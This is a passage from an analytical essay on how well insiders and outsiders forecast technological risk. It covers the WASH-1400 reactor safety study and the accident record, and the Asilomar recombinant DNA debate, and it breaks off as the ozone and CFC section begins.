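These comparisons counted only people who would die within about a year of the accident, which the summary mentioned in a footnote to the charts. For its worst accident, WASH-1400 predicted 3,300 early deaths and also up to 1,500 cancer deaths a year, mostly between 10 and 40 years later, or about 45,000 over thirty years at that rate. The gap between early and cancer deaths is wider for the average risk. WASH-1400 estimated that 100 reactors would cause 0.003 early deaths per year of operation. It also estimated that each year of operation would cause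 0.07 cancer deaths a year for about thirty years, or roughly 2 in total. The meteorite comparison therefore left out more than 99% of the deaths that WASH-1400 predicted on average. The team explained that it had no matching figures for delayed deaths from fires or earthquakes.

### The critics

Some of the critics were campaigners. *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), an independent review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged the NRC's position. The group later criticized reactor risk studies in general, listing assumptions that it said operating experience contradicted. Analysts assumed that plants always obeyed the safety rules, although the record showed more than a thousand violations a year. They also assumed that ageing did no harm and that pressure vessels, the steel tanks holding the fuel, could not fail, although brittle steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant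 to close.

This criticism applies less to WASH-1400 than the list implies. Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of a pressure vessel rupture at 1 in 10 million per year, and calculated that a rupture would have to be about 100 times more likely to affect the total. The team also checked whether selected equipment met its specifications, and raised the failure rates where it found shortcomings. But the check found that some of the protection against earthquakes was deficient, which the team called "somewhat surprising". The team still concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

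A few critics had been insiders. In February 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric, which designed boiling water reactors, and joined the campaign against nuclear power.

The most influential review came from a group that the NRC set up in July 1977. Its chairman, the physicist Harold Lewis, had led a study of reactor safety for the American Physical Society, and its seven members included past critics and past defenders of WASH-1400. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether WASH-1400's core melt probability was too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated".

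The reviewers found some mistakes that understated the risk and others that overstated it. The WASH-1400 team had probably underrated common mode failures, and had given too little reason for treating fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people as negligible. But it had also made cautious assumptions throughout and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Its statistics were poor, and some of the methods it invented were wrong. Nobody could say how far these errors cancelled out. Lewis repeated this point in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, and thought that Rasmussen agreed.

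Yet Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more, especially for ranking dangers. An analyst can know that one sequence is more likely than another without knowing the true rate of either. One member, Frank von Hippel, dissented in a footnote, doubting that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the rate of core melts was far below the limit set by experience. His doubt concerned the central issue for WASH-1400, because experience alone could not rule out rates many times higher than 1 in 20,000.

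The Lewis group also described why insiders and outsiders had learned so little from each other. WASH-1400 was so hard to follow that few people could trace a calculation through it. Useful criticisms were "immersed in a sea of others" from people with no expertise or evidence, and part of the NRC's staff had reacted with what the group called a siege mentality. In its summary of the review, the NRC acknowledged that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some cogent objections.

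The nuclear industry replied that WASH-1400 was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the risk was most likely 12 times lower than the study's average, and at most about 4 times higher. It agreed that the error bounds were too narrow, by a factor of 13. The firm was not a neutral judge, since it had supplied analysts to Rasmussen's team. A paper in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400* (1981), reports that the electricity industry's research institute reached a milder conclusion, that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily by much.

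In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the WASH-1400 executive summary and said it no longer regarded the report's overall risk estimate as reliable, but it kept the report's method.

### Small leaks and Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

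WASH-1400 had drawn attention to this kind of accident. Regulators had long concentrated on ruptures of the largest pipes, but WASH-1400 estimated that at Surry these would cause only about 3 core melts per million reactor-years, while leaks through holes between half an inch and two inches wide would cause about 20. The smaller leaks were estimated to be ten times as common, and the emergency pumps needed to handle them were not much more reliable than those for large ruptures. The team also found that mistakes by operators and maintenance workers mattered in roughly half of the safety systems. After a leak, for example, someone had to realign the emergency cooling by hand once the first supply of water ran low.

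Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave enough priority to small leaks, human error and unplanned shutdowns, which WASH-1400 had identified as important. Insiders had found the weak point through careful analysis, but the NRC still did not make enough use of their finding after more than three years and a reminder from its own reviewers.

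### Testing the estimate against the record

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, they follow the Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−rate × reactor-years).

American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. At WASH-1400's central estimate of 1 accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents was 500/20,000 = 0.025, and the chance of at least one was about 2.5%. At the study's upper bound, the chance was 14%. Someone who had put the rate at 1 in 1,000 would have given it a 39% chance. The accident was therefore about 16 times as likely on that person's estimate as on WASH-1400's central one, which is substantial evidence for the higher rate but much less than proof.

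However, a count that stops on the day of an accident exaggerates the accident rate, so the later record matters too. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and in 2011 a tsunami led to three core meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The table shows how likely each record would be under each of the study's two rates, using round figures for reactor-years.

| What is counted | Reactor-years | Number | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 | Chance at the upper bound |
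|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accidents up to Three Mile Island | 500 | 1 | 2.5% | 14% |
| US accidents up to 2026 | 5,000 | 1 | 22% | 78% |
| Accidents worldwide up to 2026 | 20,000 | 3 | 8% | 94% |
| Melted or destroyed cores worldwide up to 2026 | 20,000 | 5 | 0.4% | 71% |

The central estimate looks anywhere from unremarkable to very poor, depending on the row. The last two rows differ only in whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Counting it as one is statistically sounder, because the formula assumes independent accidents and a single wave disabled the cooling of all three reactors. But the study stated its rate per reactor, and a regulator estimating how many cores will melt has to count all three.

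Chernobyl arguably should be left out, because its reactor used graphite and had no American-style containment, and WASH-1400 covered only the water-cooled types then in use in the United States. Without it, there have been two accidents, and at a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of two or more is about 20 to 25%. Counting experimental plants would add accidents such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966. Whether Three Mile Island counts is also debatable, because about half of its core survived. WASH-1400 assumed that a core either melted completely or did not melt at all, because nobody could calculate anything in between.

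The team had also warned against applying its figure to more than 100 reactors or for more than five to ten years. It expected newer plants to be safer, which would make 1 in 20,000 too high for them. That expectation makes a worldwide record several times worse than 1 in 20,000 stronger evidence against the estimate. In the estimate's defence, the team never claimed to describe Soviet or Japanese plants.

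The three accidents give a worldwide rate of about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year, and counting the five cores separately gives 1 in 4,000. The study's central estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors by a factor of roughly three to five, but both rates fall within its upper bound of 1 in 3,300. The industry's claim that the study was 12 times too pessimistic fits the record much less well. It implies a rate of about 1 in 240,000, at which we would expect only 0.08 accidents in 20,000 reactor-years.

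### What the trees left out

WASH-1400 gives tidal waves and hurricane surges only a few lines. It describes the risk as negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. The report was about American sites, but Fukushima showed that designers can underestimate the largest wave. The wave that hit the plant was much higher than the one its sea wall was designed for.

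The accident that followed resembled the sequence at Surry. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami flooded most of the diesel generators, so the cooling failed. Rasmussen's team had understood that a reactor without electricity would melt, and had looked carefully for links between the grid, the generators and the pumps. But their analysis had no branch for one natural event that destroyed the backups at several neighbouring reactors and also kept help away.

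In a later study of Surry, Peach Bottom and three other plants, the NRC listed types of failure that earlier analysts had recognised less well, including leaking pump seals and hidden connections between systems. It also found new ways to rescue a reactor in trouble, so some corrections raised the estimated risk and others lowered it. The NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000, because too much might be missing from the calculation.

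### Learning from near misses

Serious accidents are so rare that analysts will have few to study for decades. They can learn more from the operating record by also studying precursors, events that complete part of the chain leading to a serious accident. They estimate how likely each precursor was to end in a melted core, add up these probabilities, and divide by the total reactor-years of operation over the same period. Ten events that each had a 1 in 100 chance of melting a core would count as a tenth of a core melt.

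Rasmussen's team made an early calculation of this kind after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. The team had earlier judged that a large fire was unlikely to cause a major release of radioactivity. The Browns Ferry fire started when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables. It disabled much of the emergency cooling, but the operators improvised and kept the core covered with water. The team worked out how close the plant had come to disaster and concluded that fires might melt a core about once in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the rate from all other causes. It left its total unchanged because the addition was well within the error bounds. Given one such fire in some 200 reactor-years of operation, the team's estimate implies about a 1 in 500 chance that the Browns Ferry fire would have ended in a core melt.

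The result depends on how much credit the analyst gives the operators. Lewis and colleagues thought Browns Ferry showed how well people could adapt in an emergency, and that leaving this out made WASH-1400 too pessimistic. They were also unconvinced that fires added little to the risk. Analysts will treat the fire as a minor event if they believe another crew would have managed just as well, and as a near accident if they think the crew was lucky. At Three Mile Island four years later, the operators made the accident worse by intervening.

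### Deaths, cancers and land

The risk from reactor accidents depends on how much harm they do as well as how often they happen. WASH-1400 predicted both, and its predictions of harm have a mixed record.

WASH-1400 did well at estimating early deaths. It estimated that most core melts would kill nobody in the short term, and that only about 1 in 170 would kill more than ten people. Radiation killed nobody at Three Mile Island and caused no early deaths at Fukushima. At Chernobyl, which had a type of reactor the study did not cover, about 30 workers and firefighters died within months. All three accidents caused far fewer early deaths than the 3,400 given in WASH-740, although that figure was an upper limit, not a prediction for a typical accident.

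Campaigners often took their numbers from such official worst cases. Nuclear Monitor marked the fiftieth anniversary of WASH-740 by repeating the report's casualty figures. CCNR, a Canadian campaign group, reprints the worst consequences from WASH-1400 in *All About Meltdowns*, giving totals where the study gave yearly rates. The totals are a fair reading of the study and easier to understand. But a worst case is a poor guide to the usual outcome, and WASH-1400 put the probability of its worst case at one in a billion per reactor-year.

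Forecasts of delayed cancers are much harder to check. Even for its worst accident, WASH-1400 estimated that they would raise the number of cancer deaths among 10 million people by only about 9%, too little to show up reliably against normal variation. Nobody can count such deaths after a real accident, so researchers calculate them from estimated doses. The totals for Chernobyl range from a few thousand to many tens of thousands, largely because researchers disagree about how much harm very small doses do and how many lightly exposed people to include. WASH-1400's health advisers thought that assuming harm in proportion to dose gave only an upper limit. Outsiders who forecast a very large number of cancers may have been wrong, but death records can't show whether they were.

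WASH-1400 predicted that the only delayed effect large enough to detect would be growths in the thyroid, a gland in the neck that absorbs radioactive iodine. It also warned that milk would need monitoring over a wide area. After Chernobyl, thousands of people who had been children at the time of the accident developed thyroid cancer. Many of them had drunk contaminated milk.

WASH-1400 underestimated the loss of land. In the largest accident it modeled, people would have to leave about 290 square miles, yet the exclusion zone around Chernobyl covers roughly 1,000, and the evacuation orders at Fukushima covered more than 400. The area depends on the dose a government will accept. The team calculated that lowering its 30-year dose limit from 25 to 10 rem would make the area two and a half times larger.

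WASH-1400 also treated evacuation as a way to save lives, with a cost in dollars. More than 100,000 people left their homes around Fukushima, and the Japanese authorities attribute over 2,000 deaths, mostly of elderly people, to the strain of the evacuation and the years of displacement that followed.

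## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Biologists found an easy way to make it in 1973, and some immediately worried that it could create new diseases. In 1974 they asked their colleagues to stop the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on how to restart them. Unlike nuclear engineers, who had mostly tried to show that the public was too afraid, the molecular biologists raised the alarm about their own research, and within a few years most of them thought they had exaggerated the danger.

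### Cutting, joining and copying genes

To study a gene, biologists need many copies of it. They cut it out with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a specific sequence. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, found that the restriction enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A biologist could use EcoRI to attach a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another. A bacterium carrying the plasmid would copy the gene each time it divided.

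The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Laboratories used a strain called K-12, which doctors had taken from a Stanford patient in the 1920s.

The first dispute began before anyone knew about the sticky ends. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned in 1971 to attach bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the combination into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object, because SV40 made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells and *E. coli* grows in people's intestines. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and then postponed the *E. coli* experiments.

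Some people had already been exposed to SV40 through contaminated early batches of polio vaccine. In January 1973 about 100 scientists held a first, less famous meeting at Asilomar to review the evidence on tumour viruses. They found no proof that any of the viruses caused cancer in humans, and no sign of unusual cancer rates among the several million people who had received the contaminated vaccine. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have nothing to do with the research.

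### The Berg letter

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference on nucleic acids that his group had used EcoRI to join two plasmids. The next morning the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who brought together a small group. In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Watson, Boyer and Boyer's collaborator Stanley Cohen, signed the resulting letter.

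In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They pointed out that *E. coli* can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a new gene might spread widely among people, animals or plants. They also advised care in copying ordinary animal DNA, because many animal cells contain sequences found in tumour viruses.

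They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the letter the way Brier scored rain forecasts.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium. Ephraim Anderson, who ran Britain's reference laboratory for gut bacteria, complained that the letter was pompous. But Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped his own experiments on plasmids and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

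Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, wanted a much longer delay. Its *Gene Implantation* argued that the benefits would be as valuable in 25 years as in 20, so researchers could take five or ten years to study the hazards. That is reasonable for pure research, but it leaves out patients who might need a new treatment in the meantime. The group also objected that almost everyone behind the letter directed research of this kind.

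### The arguments at Asilomar

About 150 scientists came to Asilomar from 13 countries, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. Berg chose the guests, who were mostly leading molecular biologists.

Berg and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, wanted the work to resume under safeguards. Brenner asked whether anyone present believed there was no hazard even in experiments confined to bacterial genes. He also promoted "biological containment", which meant breeding bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. Sealed rooms and careful technique fail when someone makes a mistake, but a bacterium that cannot live in the gut should do little harm even if a technician swallows it.

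Watson had changed his mind since signing the letter. He called for ending the moratorium without adopting the categories of restriction that one working group had drawn up. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on how bacteria exchange genes, was more worried that Congress would turn the provisional recommendations into law, which scientists could not easily revise as they learned more.

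Anderson attacked the working group's competence. He asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling germs that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. He and another British bacteriologist, William Smith, had brought evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other bacteria in the gut. The working group had considered the same question in its long report, but Fredrickson found that the debate moved too fast for the participants to take this in.

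Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had studied natural hybrids of SV40 and another virus. Most of his working group thought existing rules for tumour viruses were enough for most experiments. Lewis alone wrote a dissent, in which he asked scientists to wait for safer carriers before copying animal virus DNA. A day later, the group accepted that experiments putting viral DNA into bacteria should use biological as well as physical containment.

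On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that courts might hold them liable for any injuries and that government agencies might take over the rule-making. The organisers stayed up all night writing a statement, which the participants approved the next day by a show of hands. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment.

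| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Those whose hazards scientists can assess and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the host more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Those that might produce a significant cause of disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, hosts that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
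| High | Those that might do severe harm | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, hosts tested rigorously for inability to spread |

Copying random pieces of DNA from a mammal or bird required moderate containment, while DNA from a frog or a fly usually required only low containment. The organisers reasoned that warm-blooded animals were more likely to carry hidden viruses able to infect people. They also wanted scientists to defer a few experiments involving DNA from highly dangerous germs, toxin genes, or cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

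Berg and colleagues conceded that little was known about how bacteria from the laboratory survive outside it. They added that the molecular biologists who made recombinant DNA, themselves included, did not usually study this and would need help from specialists in bacterial infection and ecology.

### Scientists who wanted more restraint

Some eminent scientists thought the Asilomar rules were far too weak. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had won a Nobel Prize for research on vision, made his case at a public debate. In *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?*, Wald (1976) argued that a change to a single unit of a protein takes about six million years, on average, to become normal in a species, while biologists could now move whole blocks of genes between distant species overnight. His colleague Matthew Meselson had replied that such transfers happen in nature and that scientists were only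 speeding them up, which Wald called "a lot of speeding up."

Wald had stronger evidence for doubting that laboratories would follow the rules. Every level of containment required insect control, yet the 50-year-old building where he and Meselson worked was overrun with red ants that nobody could get rid of. He also cited a report prepared for the NIH on Fort Detrick, the US Army's centre for germ research. Despite very careful containment, its staff had had 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years. Wald wanted to confine recombinant DNA research to one or a few national or regional laboratories, away from crowded cities, and to monitor the workers' health.

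Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Crick work out the structure of DNA, objected mainly that the experiments could do something irreversible. A government can stop building reactors or making aerosol sprays, he argued, but nobody can recall a new form of life that has begun to reproduce. He also thought it foolish to choose, for the experiments, a bacterium that lives in humans.

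Robert Sinsheimer, who headed the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, attended Asilomar. He believed that evolution had kept the genes of bacteria largely separate from those of plants and animals, and that nobody knew what would happen if biologists broke down this barrier. Like Wald, he wanted to confine the research to a few secure sites.

Wald's figure of six million years has little bearing on the risk of an epidemic. It concerns how long a mutation takes to spread through a whole species, and bacteria can pass plasmids to each other within hours. Wald himself said he did not expect a recombinant organism to become the norm for its species. Chargaff's point about irreversibility is sounder, but it concerns how bad an accident would be and gives no reason to think one was likely.

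### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge review

The NIH paid for most American research in the field, so it could impose rules as a condition of its grants. According to Singer, an advisory committee spent a year and a half writing them. Fredrickson, then the NIH director, issued them in June 1976. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one designed for epidemic germs. The NIH also banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. The Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that the rules were stricter than Asilomar's.

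They also required that, for the middle of three grades of biological containment, no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to maintain the added DNA outside laboratory conditions. Curtiss bred a strain of K-12 that met this limit. It was named chi-1776 for the bicentenary of American independence.

That summer Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory alarmed Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board. None of its members did recombinant DNA research, and most had no scientific training. They included a businessman, a nurse, a doctor and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher who later wrote a history of the controversy.

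For several months the board heard and questioned scientists from both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules, with some additions. It wanted a city committee to oversee the work, and laboratories to test their bacterial strains and check whether any were surviving in the people who handled them. The council turned the recommendations into law the following month.

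The board's conclusion was much closer to Berg's position than to Wald's. This is only one case, but the outsiders had time and access to both sides, and their verdict has held up well. They also decided how much risk the residents should accept for the sake of the research, a question on which molecular biologists had no special authority.

### Could K-12 cause an epidemic?

In June 1977 about fifty scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss the bacterium *E. coli* K12. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published their papers as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*.

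In earlier experiments by Anderson and Smith, volunteers had swallowed large numbers of K-12 bacteria, which disappeared from their intestines within days. After half a century in laboratories, the strain had lost parts of its outer surface that help wild *E. coli* live in the gut.

The specialists also knew that one added gene is rarely enough to make a harmless bacterium dangerous. To cause an epidemic of gut disease, a bacterium has to survive stomach acid, attach to the intestine, outgrow its rivals, harm its host and reach new hosts in large enough numbers. These abilities depend on many genes. Researchers had added genes from disease-causing bacteria to K-12, and it still did not become a working pathogen.

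Sherwood Gorbach, the doctor who chaired the meeting, reported unanimous agreement that adding pieces of DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Curtiss had already written to the NIH that spring to say he no longer thought most experiments with K-12 were dangerous. His opinion carried weight because he had been one of the most cautious people in the field and had since spent years testing the strain.

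### The polyoma experiments

The Falmouth meeting dealt mainly with gut disease. It did not resolve Pollack's reason for telephoning Berg, which was the fear that bacteria might carry a tumour virus into people. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested this with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. They chose it because a tiny amount infects a mouse, and a blood test can then detect the mouse's antibodies. The experiment therefore had a good chance of revealing the danger if it was real.

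The team first tested the virus's DNA on its own. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles. Even so, a typical infective dose was only a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate at least a thousand times as much DNA did not become infected.

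The researchers then put the complete polyoma genome into *E. coli* in a high-containment laboratory and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the genome did not infect the mice. Polyoma DNA forms a closed ring when the virus reproduces, and splicing the DNA into a plasmid breaks that ring open. Some preparations of recombinant DNA and of bacterial viruses carried two copies of the genome joined end to end, from which a mouse cell can rebuild an intact ring. These preparations did infect mice when injected, but far less readily than polyoma itself.

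Rowe and Martin's supporters concluded that putting a tumour virus into *E. coli* made the virus much safer to handle. Critics replied that the injected double copies proved that recombinant DNA could cause an infection, and that one mouse virus could not represent every virus biologists might use. Both of the critics' points are correct, but the original fear was that bacteria living in the gut would spread a tumour virus. The feeding experiments tested that route under conditions that favoured infection and found no infection.

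### Attempts to put a number on the risk

Hardly anyone in this dispute gave a probability. One exception was the British geneticist Robin Holliday, who in 1977 broke an accident down into a chain of steps, as WASH-1400 had done for reactors. A harmful gene has to enter a bacterium, the bacterium has to escape and infect someone, and the gene has to work in that person. Multiplying the probabilities of such steps quickly gives a tiny number.

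The method has the same weakness here as with reactors. Few of the steps had been measured by 1977, and they might not be independent. A gene that helped a bacterium survive in the gut would also make it more likely to spread to other people.

The safety record was still too short to settle much. By early 1978 scientists had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and reported no harm to anyone. By the rule of three, that excludes only a rate of harm above about 1.2% per investigation, and the scientists had taken special precautions.

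Wald's figures from Fort Detrick are the best reference class anyone offered for how often physical containment fails. They average about 17 infections a year, even though the staff there handled some of the most infectious germs known and had far more reason to be careful than a university biologist. Because containment failed that often, the safety of recombinant DNA research had to depend mainly on whether the bacteria were harmless, which specialists in gut infection were best able to judge.

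### Did the insiders overestimate the danger?

The fears of 1974 now look excessive. In 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the early concern about accidentally releasing dangerous new microbes largely ill-founded, although it did not call the techniques free of risk, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an institute concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence, describes wide agreement that the research turned out to be fairly safe.

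The possibility that the containment rules had prevented accidents was a serious one in 1978, but it has become less plausible. The NIH relaxed its rules substantially at the end of that year and kept relaxing them, until most of the work took place in ordinary laboratories. Biologists have since carried out far more experiments under weaker precautions, without the epidemics that the Berg letter's signatories feared. Grace adds that the specially weakened bacteria were hardier, and so provided less protection, than people believed at the time. The safe record is less reassuring about toxin genes and highly dangerous germs, because scientists still handle those under strict controls.

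Later discoveries also count against the early fears. Biologists learned that DNA moves between species in nature more often than they had realised, which supports Meselson's reply to Wald. In 1977, teams led by Richard Roberts and Philip Sharp, who had both been at Asilomar, found that many animal genes contain long interruptions, which animal cells remove before making a protein. Bacteria cannot remove them, so a random piece of mammal DNA in *E. coli* was much less likely to produce something harmful than the working groups had assumed.

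This does not prove that Berg's judgement was poor. Fredrickson argues that critics should judge the conference only by what its participants could have known. Grace points out that the scientists who asked for caution did not necessarily think harm was more likely than not, since a person can want precautions against a disaster they think unlikely. Grace still gives more credit to those who thought the risk smaller, and found scientists divided over whether the people at Asilomar should have known better.

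The insiders erred in different directions. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer each noticed that scientists thought their own experiments safe but accepted that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained his worries away if they had affected his own work. Social pressure may have had the opposite effect, making participants look more worried than they were. Cohen and Boyer later described an atmosphere so unpleasant that people were afraid to vote as they believed.

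The difference between expertise in a technique and expertise in its hazard explains more of the error. Anderson and Smith, who knew how K-12 behaved in the gut, gave the most accurate assessment at Asilomar. Watson and Lederberg were also right that the proposed rules were too strict, but Fredrickson doesn't record Watson offering any new evidence when Singer challenged him. The outsiders who wanted more restraint than Berg, such as Wald and Chargaff, were further from the truth than he was.

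But expertise in the hazard did not guarantee an accurate judgment of the risk. Curtiss knew *E. coli* well and in 1974 wanted tighter rules than Berg did. Stanley Falkow, a specialist in bacterial disease, was also cautious at Asilomar. Anderson and Smith had an advantage over them because they had tested the strain in question. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant who voted against the statement, regretted the absence of ecologists, who might have known what usually happens when an organism arrives in a new habitat.

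### The narrow agenda and the politics of relaxation

Krimsky mainly criticised the organisers for asking too narrow a question. In *Genetic Alchemy*, a history of the controversy, he wrote that the participants mostly assessed experiments they wanted to do themselves, which left out commercial uses and possible misuse. The organisers had deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the programme, although one working group called for a treaty against military use.

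Berg and David Baltimore, another of the organisers, told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They had three and a half days, and a debate about eugenics would probably have left them with no safety rules. Baltimore also said that natural germs still make more promising weapons than artificial ones. These are reasonable defences of the agenda, but they don't answer Krimsky's complaint that people outside the field had little say in choosing it. Science for the People had sent the conference an open letter asking for public participation, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

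In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright treats the Falmouth meeting as part of a campaign to defuse the controversy and head off legislation. She argues that the organisers focused on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, the question with the most reassuring answer. Officials and journalists then treated that answer as if it covered every hazard. But K-12 might still pass a plasmid to a tougher wild strain, for example, or a hormone-producing bacterium might harm the person handling it.

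Letters between the scientists support part of Wright's case. In September 1977 Berg (1977) sent Daniel Nathans, who had also signed the 1974 letter, four drafts of a joint public statement on recombinant DNA. Berg wrote that the statement might no longer be needed, because he had just heard that Senator Edward Kennedy was withdrawing a bill to regulate the research. He also hoped to persuade a committee of the National Academy to oppose legislation. The following February, with a new bill coming, Nathans (1978) agreed that it was a good time to speak out. He advised Berg to remove a reference to the public's anxiety.

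Berg and Nathans clearly timed their statement to influence Congress. But Anderson and Smith had presented their evidence on K-12 in February 1975, before Congress had any such bill to consider, and Curtiss changed his mind after years of laboratory work. Political pressure probably affected which findings scientists publicised and when, but it cannot explain why the hazards Wright said they had neglected did not cause an epidemic either after the rules were relaxed.

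### The 2025 meeting and the warning about mirror life

Scientists met at Asilomar again in February 2025 to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary. One of their five themes was organisms intended for release, such as modified crops or microbes that clean up pollution. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, an organiser's account, argues that the scientists of 1975 largely equated physical containment with safety. That approach gives little guidance about organisms meant to live outdoors.

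Two months before that meeting, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. Chemists can already make some of the mirror-image versions. A bacterium built entirely from them was probably at least a decade away, but the scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants. They asked other scientists not to build such a bacterium unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

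Some of the signatories had worked towards making mirror cells, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up that line of research. Like Berg, they were insiders who warned of a risk though no accident had occurred. They also recruited immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease before going public, so people who study infection examined the argument from the start.

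## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers sold them from the 1930s as refrigerants and later as the propellant in spray cans. In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer. The ozone in this layer, about 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs much of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

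The biologists at Asilomar had warned about their own experiments, and the epidemics they feared never came. The warning about CFCs came from atmospheric chemists, who had no part in making the chemicals but were the experts on the harm. The manufacturers, who were the insiders, disputed the warning for more than a decade, and the harm did follow. Scientists from other fields also took sides.

### The chlorine cycle

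James Lovelock, a British chemist and inventor, detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard". That year two chemists with no background in atmospheric science, Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, who had just joined Rowland's laboratory, began to work out where the CFCs would end up.

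CFCs made good refrigerants because they hardly react with anything. They also barely dissolve in water, as Rowland and Molina (1975) noted in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment*, so rain doesn't wash them out. Molina and Rowland concluded that CFCs must drift upwards until, above about 20 kilometres, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through two reactions:

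Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

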